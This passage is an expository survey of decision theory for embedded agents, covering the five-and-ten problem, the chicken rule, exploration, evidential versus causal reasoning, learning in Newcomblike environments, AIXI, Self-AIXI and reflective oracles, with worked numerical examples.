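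An agent that maximizes has to compare actions, so it also relies on conditionals about actions it doesn't take. Real agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein shows that a more modest agent has the same weakness. This agent takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. If the fallback is to take the ten, the agent may prove that taking the ten would earn 1, and so take the five instead. The proof's conclusion is then vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the ten.

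An agent that settles for a fixed goal avoids the trap but may take less than it could get. If its goal is at least four dollars, it could meet that goal by taking the five and ignoring the ten.

### Dividing by zero

An agent that reasons with probabilities meets the problem in another form. The usual way to calculate the expected value of an action is to condition on it, which means asking how likely each result is given that the agent takes the action. The probability of result B given action A is

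P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take A, then P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. So the agent has no estimate for the actions it has ruled out.

Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own program and its situation should already know what it will do. Real agents can't work out all the consequences of what they know, but they may still work out what they will do.

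People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the ten can still ask what would happen if she took the five. The answer is easy if she considers only the money, but if she also thinks about herself, she may conclude something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because she takes the ten anyway. The agent in the example makes equally absurd predictions about taking the ten, but it bases its choice on them.

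Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can yet explain exactly what it means to say that an action would lead to an outcome, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum of money. They don't expect future machines to break down by inferring their own actions.

### Doubt and random actions

The simplest repair is to point out that no agent is ever quite certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This prevents the division by zero but doesn't make the resulting estimates sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, but a damaged agent would also do other things worth −100 in total. The agent's expected total given that it goes right is −90, so it keeps going left, even though its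 probabilities are accurate and the right path is better.

Doubt about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason that, if it does face the problem, it should take the five.

A stronger fix is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, like the program that walked along the cliff. After enough similar choices, it will have taken the ten several times and received ten dollars each time. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, though, or it could treat its ordinary choices as a separate case and learn nothing about them from its experiments. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of which one it will take.

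Exploration is obviously risky when an agent tries an action it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. It can also mislead the agent about what an action is worth. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal. A policy of stealing would lose the agent the job, but a single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or might not think it worth punishing. Exploring by stealing at random would therefore show the agent only the value of an unexpected theft.

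In the comments under abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes an agent whose twin runs the same program and faces the same two bills. If the twins take different bills, both get nothing. Suppose each usually takes the five but explores the ten one time in a hundred, independently of the other. Taking the ten then earns 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average, while taking the five earns 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Both agents learn from accurate experience that the five is better, although a program that always took the ten would earn 10.

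### Playing chicken with the proof

The *chicken rule* is a counterpart to exploration for agents that reason by proof. Under this rule, an agent that finds a proof that it won't take some action immediately takes that action. The agent resembles the AI that defies every forecast, but here the defiance is useful because it prevents a logically sound system from ever proving what the agent will do.

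Suppose A applies the chicken rule before anything else. The system can easily prove that if A returns 10, U returns 10. If it could also prove C, which says that U returns 0 if A returns 10, the two together would prove that A doesn't return 10. The rule would then make A return 10, so U would return 10 and C would be false. A sound system proves nothing false, so it can't prove C, and A can find the proof that returning 10 makes U return 10.

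Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and concluded that only playing chicken guarantees that they behave optimally. If an agent lacks this rule for some action, there could be a proof that it won't take that action, no matter how much the action would earn.

The rule depends on a thorough search for proofs. Garrabrant points out that an erratic theorem prover might never prove "I take the five" but might prove "I take the five, and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule doesn't cover the second sentence, so the spurious reasoning could still succeed.

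The same difficulty affects *logical inductors*, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the fix that corresponds to the chicken rule. With either fix, the agent gets sensible estimates by making itself harder to predict.

### Supposing something false

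Another approach is to ask what *would* happen if the agent took an action, rather than what is likely *given* that it does. Causal decision theory does this by intervention. It cuts the action off from its causes, sets it to the value in question, and leaves everything the action doesn't affect unchanged. In the five-and-ten problem, setting A's output to 10 gives a result of 10.

This method gives the right answer, but only after someone specifies which part of the world is the action. It gives the wrong answer in the case of the twin, because setting one agent's output to 10 doesn't change the twin's output. If the twin takes the five, the method implies that the agent should take the five too.

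A *logical counterfactual* would instead suppose that the program returns 10 wherever it runs, which would change the twin's output too. But if the program actually returns 5, this is mathematically impossible, and no one has a satisfactory account of which other mathematical facts to keep fixed. Garrabrant conjectured that lengths of proofs might help. Roughly, when "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "not X", Y is what would happen if X were true.

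*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this idea fails. The agent can return 2 and earn 5, or return 1 and earn 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. It returns 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so earns 10. Mathematicians overwhelmingly think Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it is, returning 1 would earn 10, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent finds no proof and returns 2.

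Worse, the system does prove that if the agent returned 1, it would earn 0. The agent would return 1 only if the system had in effect proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. The system has no proof, of any length, that the agent doesn't return 1. So the agent can't foresee its own choice by this kind of proof, but the conjecture still favors the wrong conditional.

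The problem looks easy from outside, where a designer can try one program in the agent's place, then another, and compare their earnings. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* recommends keeping this external view separate from the agent's own. If a program will always take the ten, it makes little sense to ask what it would have earned with the five, but one can ask what a different program would have earned. Demski and Garrabrant agree that people usually reason about such problems this way. They add that a person who can swap one agent for another has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the task. The evaluator in the oracle experiment would also need someone to make this separation, or would have to make it while reflecting, as Christiano hoped when he left the meaning of do(a) to the judges.

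### What an action reveals

When an agent makes a series of choices, its later actions can also be evidence about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) show in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that it matters which of its actions the agent treats as evidence.

They begin with single choices. The world has a hidden state s, which may influence both the agent's action a and what it observes, e. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, while causal decision theory doesn't:

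Evidential: P(e|a) = Σ over s of P(s|a) × P(e|s, a)

Causal: P(e|do(a)) = Σ over s of P(s) × P(e|s, a)

The agent's model must assign every action a positive probability to avoid division by zero, even though the agent's real policy is deterministic.

Their example is a parasite that makes people like cats. Half the population has it, and being infected has a value of −10. An infected person pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy person with probability 0.2. Petting has a value of 1 and doesn't cause infection. An evidential agent values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, because petting suggests that it is infected, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten.

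The essay on external problems repeats Demski's criticism that infected agents in this example can't be more likely to pet kittens if every agent follows evidential decision theory, since none of them would pet a kitten. The statistics must describe other kinds of agents. An evidential agent that fully understood its own reasoning might therefore conclude that its choice revealed nothing about its health.

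### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

For a series of choices, let h be the history so far, π the policy and μ the agent's model of the world, which includes probabilities for its own actions. Let u(e) be the worth of an observation. Everitt and colleagues define three values for taking action a after h and then following π:

Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ over e of μ(e|h, a) × { u(e) + V(next) }

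Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ over e of μ(e|h, a, all later actions follow π) × { u(e) + V(next) }

Causal: V(h, a) = Σ over e of μ(e|h, do(a)) × { u(e) + V(next) }

Here V(next) is the value, defined in the same way, of the action that π selects after observing e. It is 0 after the last step. Each theory then recommends a policy in which every action is best by that theory's values when the agent takes it, so the agent never plans to make a choice that it would later abandon.

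An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans as evidence, including plans for situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later actions as well gives no new information about what the agent will observe now, so causal decision theory has only one version.

The theories disagree when the agent in the parasite example can first see a doctor, who charges 4 and cures any infection. An agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Neither evidential agent will pet the kitten if it meets one.

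An action-evidential agent gives itself a 50 percent chance of infection when it decides about the doctor. With probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, it is infected and meets no kitten, which costs 10. With probability 0.6, it meets a kitten and leaves it alone. Its chance of infection is then

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8) = 1/21.

Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Paying 4 is better.

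A policy-evidential agent already treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence about whether it is infected. In the model, three cases fit its policy: it is infected and meets no kitten (probability 0.2), it is infected and ignores a kitten (0.02), or it is healthy and ignores a kitten (0.4). Its chance of infection is therefore 0.22/0.62, or about 35 percent. Skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, so the agent doesn't go.

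| Theory | Own actions that count as evidence when choosing | Skipping the doctor | Seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | only past ones | −4.4 | −4 | see the doctor |
| Action-evidential | past ones and the next one | −4.3 | −4 | see the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | past ones, the next one and planned ones | −3.5 | −4 | skip the doctor |

The policy-evidential result is fragile. The probability of being infected and meeting no kitten is 0.2, half of the 0.4 in the earlier calculation, because the model gives the agent a meaningless choice after it falls ill. Each option has a probability of one half, and only one fits the policy. If that option had a probability close to 1, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and this agent would go to the doctor too. Its estimate of its own health therefore depends on how the modeler describes a choice that affects nothing.

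### Paying to change a later choice

Everitt and colleagues also extend *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

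Suppose that, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs because it foresees that without the contract it would take both boxes, which it values at $501,000. With the contract, it will take one box and the predictor will know this, which is worth $700,000. The agent is paying to change its own later choice, as the sophisticated Ann did when she paid a friend to take her home. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an evidential agent values taking one box without the contract at $990,000, so it does not sign.

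But an evidential agent may turn down free information. If it looked into the closed box first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. It foresees this and assigns looking a value of only $501,000, so it prefers not to look. A causal agent is indifferent between looking and not looking.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much the agent ends up with. By that standard, causal agents do badly in the versions of Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the parasite problem, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. They add that none of these definitions captures the purely logical link between an agent and a copy of its program.

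### Learning in a world that reacts to the policy

An agent might avoid these puzzles by learning the value of each action from experience, without any theory of itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such agents when the environment responds to their policy as well as their actions, as other drivers respond to a car known to give way.

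They define a *Newcomblike decision process*, which is a Markov decision process whose rewards and next states can also depend on π. In their small version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is always better by 5 for a fixed policy, but the policy as a whole earns

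p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest value given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy here, and it earns 5 instead of 10. Other problems, such as the coordination game between two copies of an AI, have several such policies, and some are worse than others.

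The central theorem concerns agents that increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. If such an agent's policy settles, it settles on a strongly ratifiable one, at least in the states the agent keeps visiting. The theorem covers Sarsa and Q-learning if they explore enough, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment changes smoothly with the policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a strongly ratifiable policy is optimal, but in Newcomb's problem the best policy isn't strongly ratifiable, so these agents can't settle on it.

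Exploration, the usual remedy for the five-and-ten problem, is part of the cause. An agent that keeps trying both boxes keeps finding that taking both pays 5 more than taking one. If the agent eventually stops exploring, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it keeps taking must be equally valuable. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the agent could settle on taking one box.

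### Agents that never settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment changes smoothly with the policy. But a learning agent may be unable to reach it.

In Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses his city with the same probabilities. Surviving is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy, and also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. An agent that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't settle on this policy. While it favors Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo comes to look better. Once the agent switches, Death does too, and Damascus comes to look better again. The agent keeps switching because it never chooses both cities equally often within a single policy.

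A *softmax* agent is more likely to choose actions that look better to it, but it doesn't always choose the best-looking one, so it can settle on a mixture of actions. Bell and colleagues tested such an agent on a version of the problem in which Aleppo is somewhat safer and the only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3. Over thousands of simulated runs, the agent reliably found this policy if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough.

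But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often, and whenever the agent comes close to it, learning pushes the agent away.

A more familiar example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best the agent can do is always play the same move, such as rock, so that every game is a draw. But then paper looks better, because it beats rock. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks better, and after that rock again. Only when the agent plays all three equally often does no move look better than the others, and that policy averages −3 per game. In simulations, agents of both kinds kept changing their play. Those that nearly always took the best-looking action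 spent longer and longer on each move before switching. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that learning never settles in this game.

They expect most real situations to be only partly like these. Most of what surrounds a self-driving car, for example, responds to its movements and not to its policy. An agent could also learn to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. That would avoid these failures in principle, but they consider its practicality an open question.

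## Agents that predict their own future actions

An agent can forecast its own later actions and value its present action assuming the forecast is true. The forecast influences what the agent does, and what it does becomes evidence for the next forecast. Theorists have studied when this process leads to good behavior, mostly with ideal agents that no computer could run. AIXI, the best known of these ideal agents, does not forecast its own actions.

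### AIXI

Hutter proposed the agent AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as acting in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and tries to maximize the total reward still to come. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could describe, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

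Let ξ (xi) be this weighted mixture of environments, h the history so far, and e the next observation together with its reward r. With discounting, AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σ over e of ξ(e|h, a) × { r + γ × max over a′ of Q(hae, a′) }

The value AIXI assigns to an action is the optimal value Q*, calculated with AIXI's beliefs instead of the true probabilities. AIXI doesn't need to forecast its own behavior because maximizing over later actions determines what they will be.

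AIXI can't represent itself correctly. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with estimates that only rise. The mixture ξ belongs to this class. But AIXI also has to find the action with the highest value, and estimates that may still rise don't settle which of two values is greater. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI therefore falls outside the class, as does any environment that contains another AIXI.

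The usual guarantee of accurate prediction requires a *grain of truth*, which means the agent gives the truth some positive weight from the start. If it does, its predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected total error over all time, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ of that weight, so a weight of one in a thousand allows about ten bits of error. Two AIXIs in the same world have no such guarantee when predicting each other.

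### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues (2023) introduced a different agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. It has a second mixture, ζ (zeta), of hypotheses about its own policy. If ω(π|h) is the weight of policy π after history h, the agent expects to take action a with probability

ζ(a|h) = Σ over π of ω(π|h) × π(a|h)

After each action, it multiplies the weight of every policy by the probability that the policy gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It values its options by

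Q(h, a) = Σ over e of ξ(e|h, a) × { r + γ × V(hae) if later actions follow ζ }

and takes the best one. So it uses an on-policy value, as the realistic agent did, but with a forecast of its policy that it has learned from its own behavior.

Choosing the best action given a fixed forecast is one step of policy improvement, with ζ in place of the evaluator's reference policy μ. Self-AIXI's improved actions enter its history, so ζ comes to predict them without anyone having to update it, and the next improvement starts from a better forecast. At first, the agent effectively plans one step ahead. Once ζ predicts that behavior, choosing the best action given ζ amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on.

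*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

### How a forecast can change the next one

Suppose the AI with the powerful tool faces its two choices afresh every day and counts only that day's result. It has two hypotheses about how it would use the tool: it is careful and always uses it well, or it is careless and uses it well half the time. If it gives each a weight of 0.5, it forecasts good use with probability

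0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Building is then worth 30 × 0.75 − 20 = 2.5. Leaving is worth 2, so the AI builds the tool.

No choice follows the second one, so the AI compares 10 with −20 and uses the tool well. A careful AI would certainly do this, while a careless one would do it half the time. The probability the AI assigns to being careful therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, and building looks even better the next day.

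| Day | Weight of "careful" | Forecast probability of good use | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 8.3 |

The value approaches 10, which is the optimal value.

Now suppose the weight of "careful" starts at 0.4 instead. The forecast probability of good use is 0.7, building is worth 1, and the AI does not build the tool. It learns nothing about how it would have used the tool, so it makes the same forecast every day after that. Any starting weight below 14/30, or about 0.47, leads to this result.

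The AI is the same in both cases. If it ever had the tool, it would compare 10 with −20 and use the tool well. So "careful" is the true hypothesis and has a positive weight from the start, but the AI's caution keeps it from ever testing that hypothesis and finding out that its forecast is wrong. This differs from the coordination problem, where the evaluator's bad forecast of A came true.

### When self-prediction leads to the best plan

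Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's under two conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that ζ gives positive weight to the policy it actually has. The example meets this condition. The second, which they call *sensibly off-policy*, is harder to meet.

The gap in a situation is the value of the best continuation minus the value of the forecast one. For each action, the agent can calculate the gap it expects to face afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues' version of the condition requires that, from some time on, the largest of these expected gaps is on average at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, where α is less than 1/γ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the largest expected gap can therefore average only about 11 percent more than the expected gap after the action the agent takes.

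Following the gap from one step to the next explains this limit. Suppose the forecast has become accurate for the actions the agent takes. Each of those actions is the best one against the forecast, so the present gap is at most γ times the largest expected gap at the next step. The condition then implies that the present gap is at most γ(1 + α) times the expected gap on the agent's actual path. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.05, that factor is 0.945 per step, or about 0.0035 over a hundred steps. Since no gap can exceed a fixed maximum, the present gap must be zero in the limit.

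The earlier proof for discounted problems needed no such condition because it assumed that the AI chose well everywhere. Self-AIXI's forecast becomes reliable only in situations it encounters, so the theorem needs an extra condition to cover the rest. The AI that never builds the tool violates this condition. Having the tool is worth 10 under the best continuation and 1 under the forecast, so building leads to a gap of 9. Leaving leads to a gap of 0, so the condition would require 9 to be less than (1 + α) × 0, which is false for every α.

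Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses would satisfy the condition, apart from some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this by showing that an agent with AIXI's preference for short programs can fail to converge even in a computable environment and with a grain of truth. In their proof, they choose the programming language that determines which programs count as short, so the result doesn't show that failure is common.

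Planning further ahead only partly solves the problem. If the AI worked out its best choice at the second step instead of forecasting what it would do, it would value building at 10. But an AI that plans two steps ahead and then relies on the forecast can make the same mistake about the third step. Meulemans and colleagues' result holds for any fixed number of steps. If the number grows without limit and the calculation errors shrink to zero, the agent's plans approach the best ones and the extra condition is unnecessary. But planning that far ahead gives up much of the appeal of self-prediction, since *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents Self-AIXI as a way to approximate AIXI without an exhaustive search of future action sequences.

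Another remedy is to act at random now and then. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Cole Wyeth's criticism that Catt and colleagues' proof relies on unjustified assumptions. It proposes a version of Self-AIXI that usually takes the best action but, with a small probability τ, picks at random from all available actions. It argues that, even without the assumptions Wyeth criticized, this agent comes within a small margin of the best possible performance in the long run.

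With τ = 0.1, the AI that starts with a weight of 0.4 on "careful" would build the tool by accident about one day in twenty. A single good use would raise that weight to 0.57 and the value of building to about 3.6, so the AI would start to build on purpose. Its hypotheses would have to allow for occasional random moves. It would also misuse the tool one time in twenty, which lowers the long-run value of building from 10 to 8.5.

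### Why an agent's policy may be missing from its own hypotheses

Both the original theorem and the examples assume that the agent's hypotheses include its actual policy. This was easy to arrange in the tool example, but it is hard in general because the policy depends on the hypotheses. Suppose the designers list a thousand policies that the agent might have. The best action given the resulting forecast may belong to a policy that isn't on the list. Adding that policy changes the forecast, which may change the best action, so the agent's actual policy may still not be on the list. Catt and colleagues did not prove that their set of policies included Self-AIXI's own.

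Two agents that predict each other face the same regress. They need a set of hypotheses that still contains their policies after they have used the set to choose those policies. Reflective oracles can provide such a set for agents like AIXI, but ordinary programs can't.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted a foundation for game theory whose players are ordinary parts of the world. If the players and their environment are all ordinary programs, a program that tries to predict another perfectly may face one that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts. They therefore let programs consult a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

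The oracle is given a number p and a program M, which outputs 1 or 0 and may use random numbers. It must answer yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

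- If x = 1, the program never outputs 1, so the answer should have been no.
- If x is greater than 1/2 but less than 1, the true probability is still below one half, so the oracle was not allowed to answer yes at all.
- If x is less than 1/2, the true probability is above one half, so the answer should always have been yes.
- If x = 1/2, the true probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random.

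Only x = 1/2 is consistent. The contrary AI made every forecast false when its behavior switched abruptly at one half, but a program with a reflective oracle can't switch that abruptly. It has to query the oracle to find out which side of one half a probability lies on, and the oracle's answers are random when the probability is exactly one half. The program therefore randomizes between going left and going right at that point, and some mixture of the two makes the forecast true.

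The program can still find a probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The first question is whether the probability is above 1/2, and the second is whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. Twenty questions are enough to find the probability to within about one part in a million. A random answer does no harm, because it occurs only when the probability is exactly at the dividing point.

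Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, as mathematical objects, for all such programs at once. Later work showed that an ordinary program could approximate some of these oracles with guesses that converge on the right answers, although it could never compute how close its guesses were.

### Why several oracles may be consistent

Consistency often doesn't determine the oracle's answers. Suppose a program asks the same question about itself but outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. An oracle that always answers yes is right, because the program then always outputs 1. An oracle that always answers no is also right, as is one that answers yes half the time. These are three different reflective oracles, and the definition doesn't single one out.

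In the coordination game between two copies of an AI, the result also depends on which reflective oracle the copies use to predict each other. One oracle leads both to choose A, and another leads both to choose B, which is the better result. The evaluator could select the better result, but a reflective oracle only has to be consistent, so it may lead both copies to choose A.

The agents must also share an oracle. One oracle could lead both agents to choose A while another could lead both to choose B, and each would be right about programs that consult it. If the agents consulted different oracles, one would choose A and the other B, and they would get nothing.

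With a reflective oracle, the set of hypotheses can include the agents that use the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and Meulemans and colleagues both use reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth about itself. A grain of truth guarantees accurate forecasts along the path the agent actually takes. It doesn't ensure good plans, because the AI that never built the tool had a grain of truth and still planned badly.

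### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights in ζ, and its observations change only the weights in ξ. Meulemans and colleagues think an embedded agent should also know that its own behavior may be evidence about other agents, which Self-AIXI misses. For example, two AI systems built from the same model are likely to behave alike.

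Their agents therefore have a single set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis, λ (lambda), is a "universe" that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. Let ρ (rho) be the weighted mixture of universes and w(λ|h) the weight of λ after history h. When the agent considers an action, it first changes the weights as if it had already taken that action,

w(λ|h, a) = w(λ|h) × λ(a|h) / ρ(a|h),

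and then predicts what it will observe:

ρ(e|h, a) = Σ over λ of w(λ|h, a) × λ(e|h, a)

An action can thus affect the prediction both by causing the observation within each universe and by indicating which universe the agent is in. This is the action-evidential rule from the parasite example.

Meulemans and colleagues define several agents that use this model. The *embedded Bayes-optimal agent* plans its whole future, using ρ(e|h, a) to choose the best action at every later step, so it ignores its forecast of its own actions. A *k-step planner* chooses the best action at each of its next k steps and assumes that it will act as it forecasts after that. With k = 1, it resembles Self-AIXI, except that its beliefs about itself and the world are connected.

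They give two reasons for treating actions as evidence. Doing so allows new kinds of cooperation, and it fits current AI models that predict both actions and observations, since these models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is right, and evidential reasoning does badly in the parasite example.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

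In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Suppose two embedded agents play a game repeatedly, and each considers only its payoff in the current round. They run the same program but don't know this. Each assigns probability 0.2 to the other being an exact copy and 0.8 to the other's policy being unrelated to its own. If c is the probability an agent assigns to the other being a copy, cooperating is worth 2c − 1 more to it than defecting, so it cooperates once c exceeds one half.

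At first both defect. But a matching record is also evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far. An unrelated pair would both have done so with probability m², and a pair of copies with probability m, because they have only one policy between them. The probability that they are copies is therefore

c = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m).

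With illustrative values of m, the agents behave as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of being copies (c) | Advantage of cooperating (2c − 1) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.60 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | +0.11 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on, and each further match makes them more confident that they are copies. But if m never fell below 0.25, because many of the policies they considered defected forever, c would never exceed one half and the agents would defect forever.

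The result depends on the weights the agents start with. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favors copies, because describing one program used twice takes about half as many bits as describing two unrelated programs of similar length. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, always connects an agent's policy with its environment to some extent, and very strongly in some universes. These results make beliefs about copies natural, but they don't show that the weight of "copy" will be high enough for cooperation in any given game.

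An agent that kept separate beliefs about itself and the world could also cooperate, but only if it gave enough weight to an environment that copies its action as soon as it chooses. It would then cooperate because it falsely believed that doing so *caused* the other player to cooperate. The embedded agent makes the same choice while correctly understanding what causes what.

### What an agent believes about actions it won't take

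Once the copies predict themselves well, they learn nothing new from cooperating and would learn something only from defecting. Suppose one copy thinks there is a 99.9 percent chance that both will cooperate and a 0.1 percent chance that both will defect. If it supposes that it defects, it rules out the first case and concludes that the other copy will certainly defect too. It therefore values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 2. These values would be the same even if the chance that both defect were a millionth of 0.1 percent.

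Classical game theory instead keeps the other player's choice fixed when it considers a departure. Defecting against a player who cooperates is worth 3, so mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. Its beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong.
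- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also judge departures by a common distribution over universes, which specifies how their policies depend on each other.

Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium in both senses, given a suitable distribution. But under the second definition, what counts as an equilibrium depends heavily on the distribution. Whoever specifies it has to decide which dependencies between the agents are real, much as a causal theorist has to decide which part of the world is the action.

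Their main results, with the assumptions each one needs, are as follows:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| The agent's forecasts of its actions and observations become accurate | a positive weight on the actual universe |
| In a repeated game with known payoffs, fully planning agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium | the same, and a positive probability for every possible history |
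| They also approach the behavior of an embedded equilibrium | the same, and identical mixtures for all agents |
| Agents that plan a fixed number of steps approach an equilibrium of a related kind in more general environments | the first two assumptions, the sensibly off-policy condition and further conditions on their beliefs |
| Agents that plan ever further ahead do so as well | the first two assumptions, and errors of calculation that shrink to zero |

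The requirement that every history have a positive probability is there to prevent division by zero.

To show that the first assumption can be met, Meulemans and colleagues build sets of universes that include their own agents. One construction uses reflective oracles and allows full planning. The other uses a new predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*, which considers universes whose inhabitants consult that same predictor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictor's probabilities, and again answers at random when a probability exactly equals the number in the question. They prove that such a predictor exists, but don't know whether there is only one for a given set of starting weights.

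The two devices have different drawbacks. A program that queries a reflective oracle may run forever without producing an output, and the oracle can then assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The universal inductor leaves that probability unassigned, but it limits how many queries a program can make before each output, so its agents can plan only a finite number of steps. Its agents must also all start with the same weights.

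Neither construction makes the agents' behavior good. In the general setting, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, Meulemans and colleagues prove that every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent may wrongly believe that any departure from its present policy would be disastrous. If it never departs from that policy, it never discovers the mistake, even though it predicts its own behavior accurately.

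## Letting a human overseer supply the foresight

The evaluator in the oracle experiment knows what the AI will do next. Nobody can build such an evaluator, so several proposals use a human overseer instead, who can only guess at the AI's later actions. The AI usually has to predict the overseer's ratings, because no one has time to rate every action.

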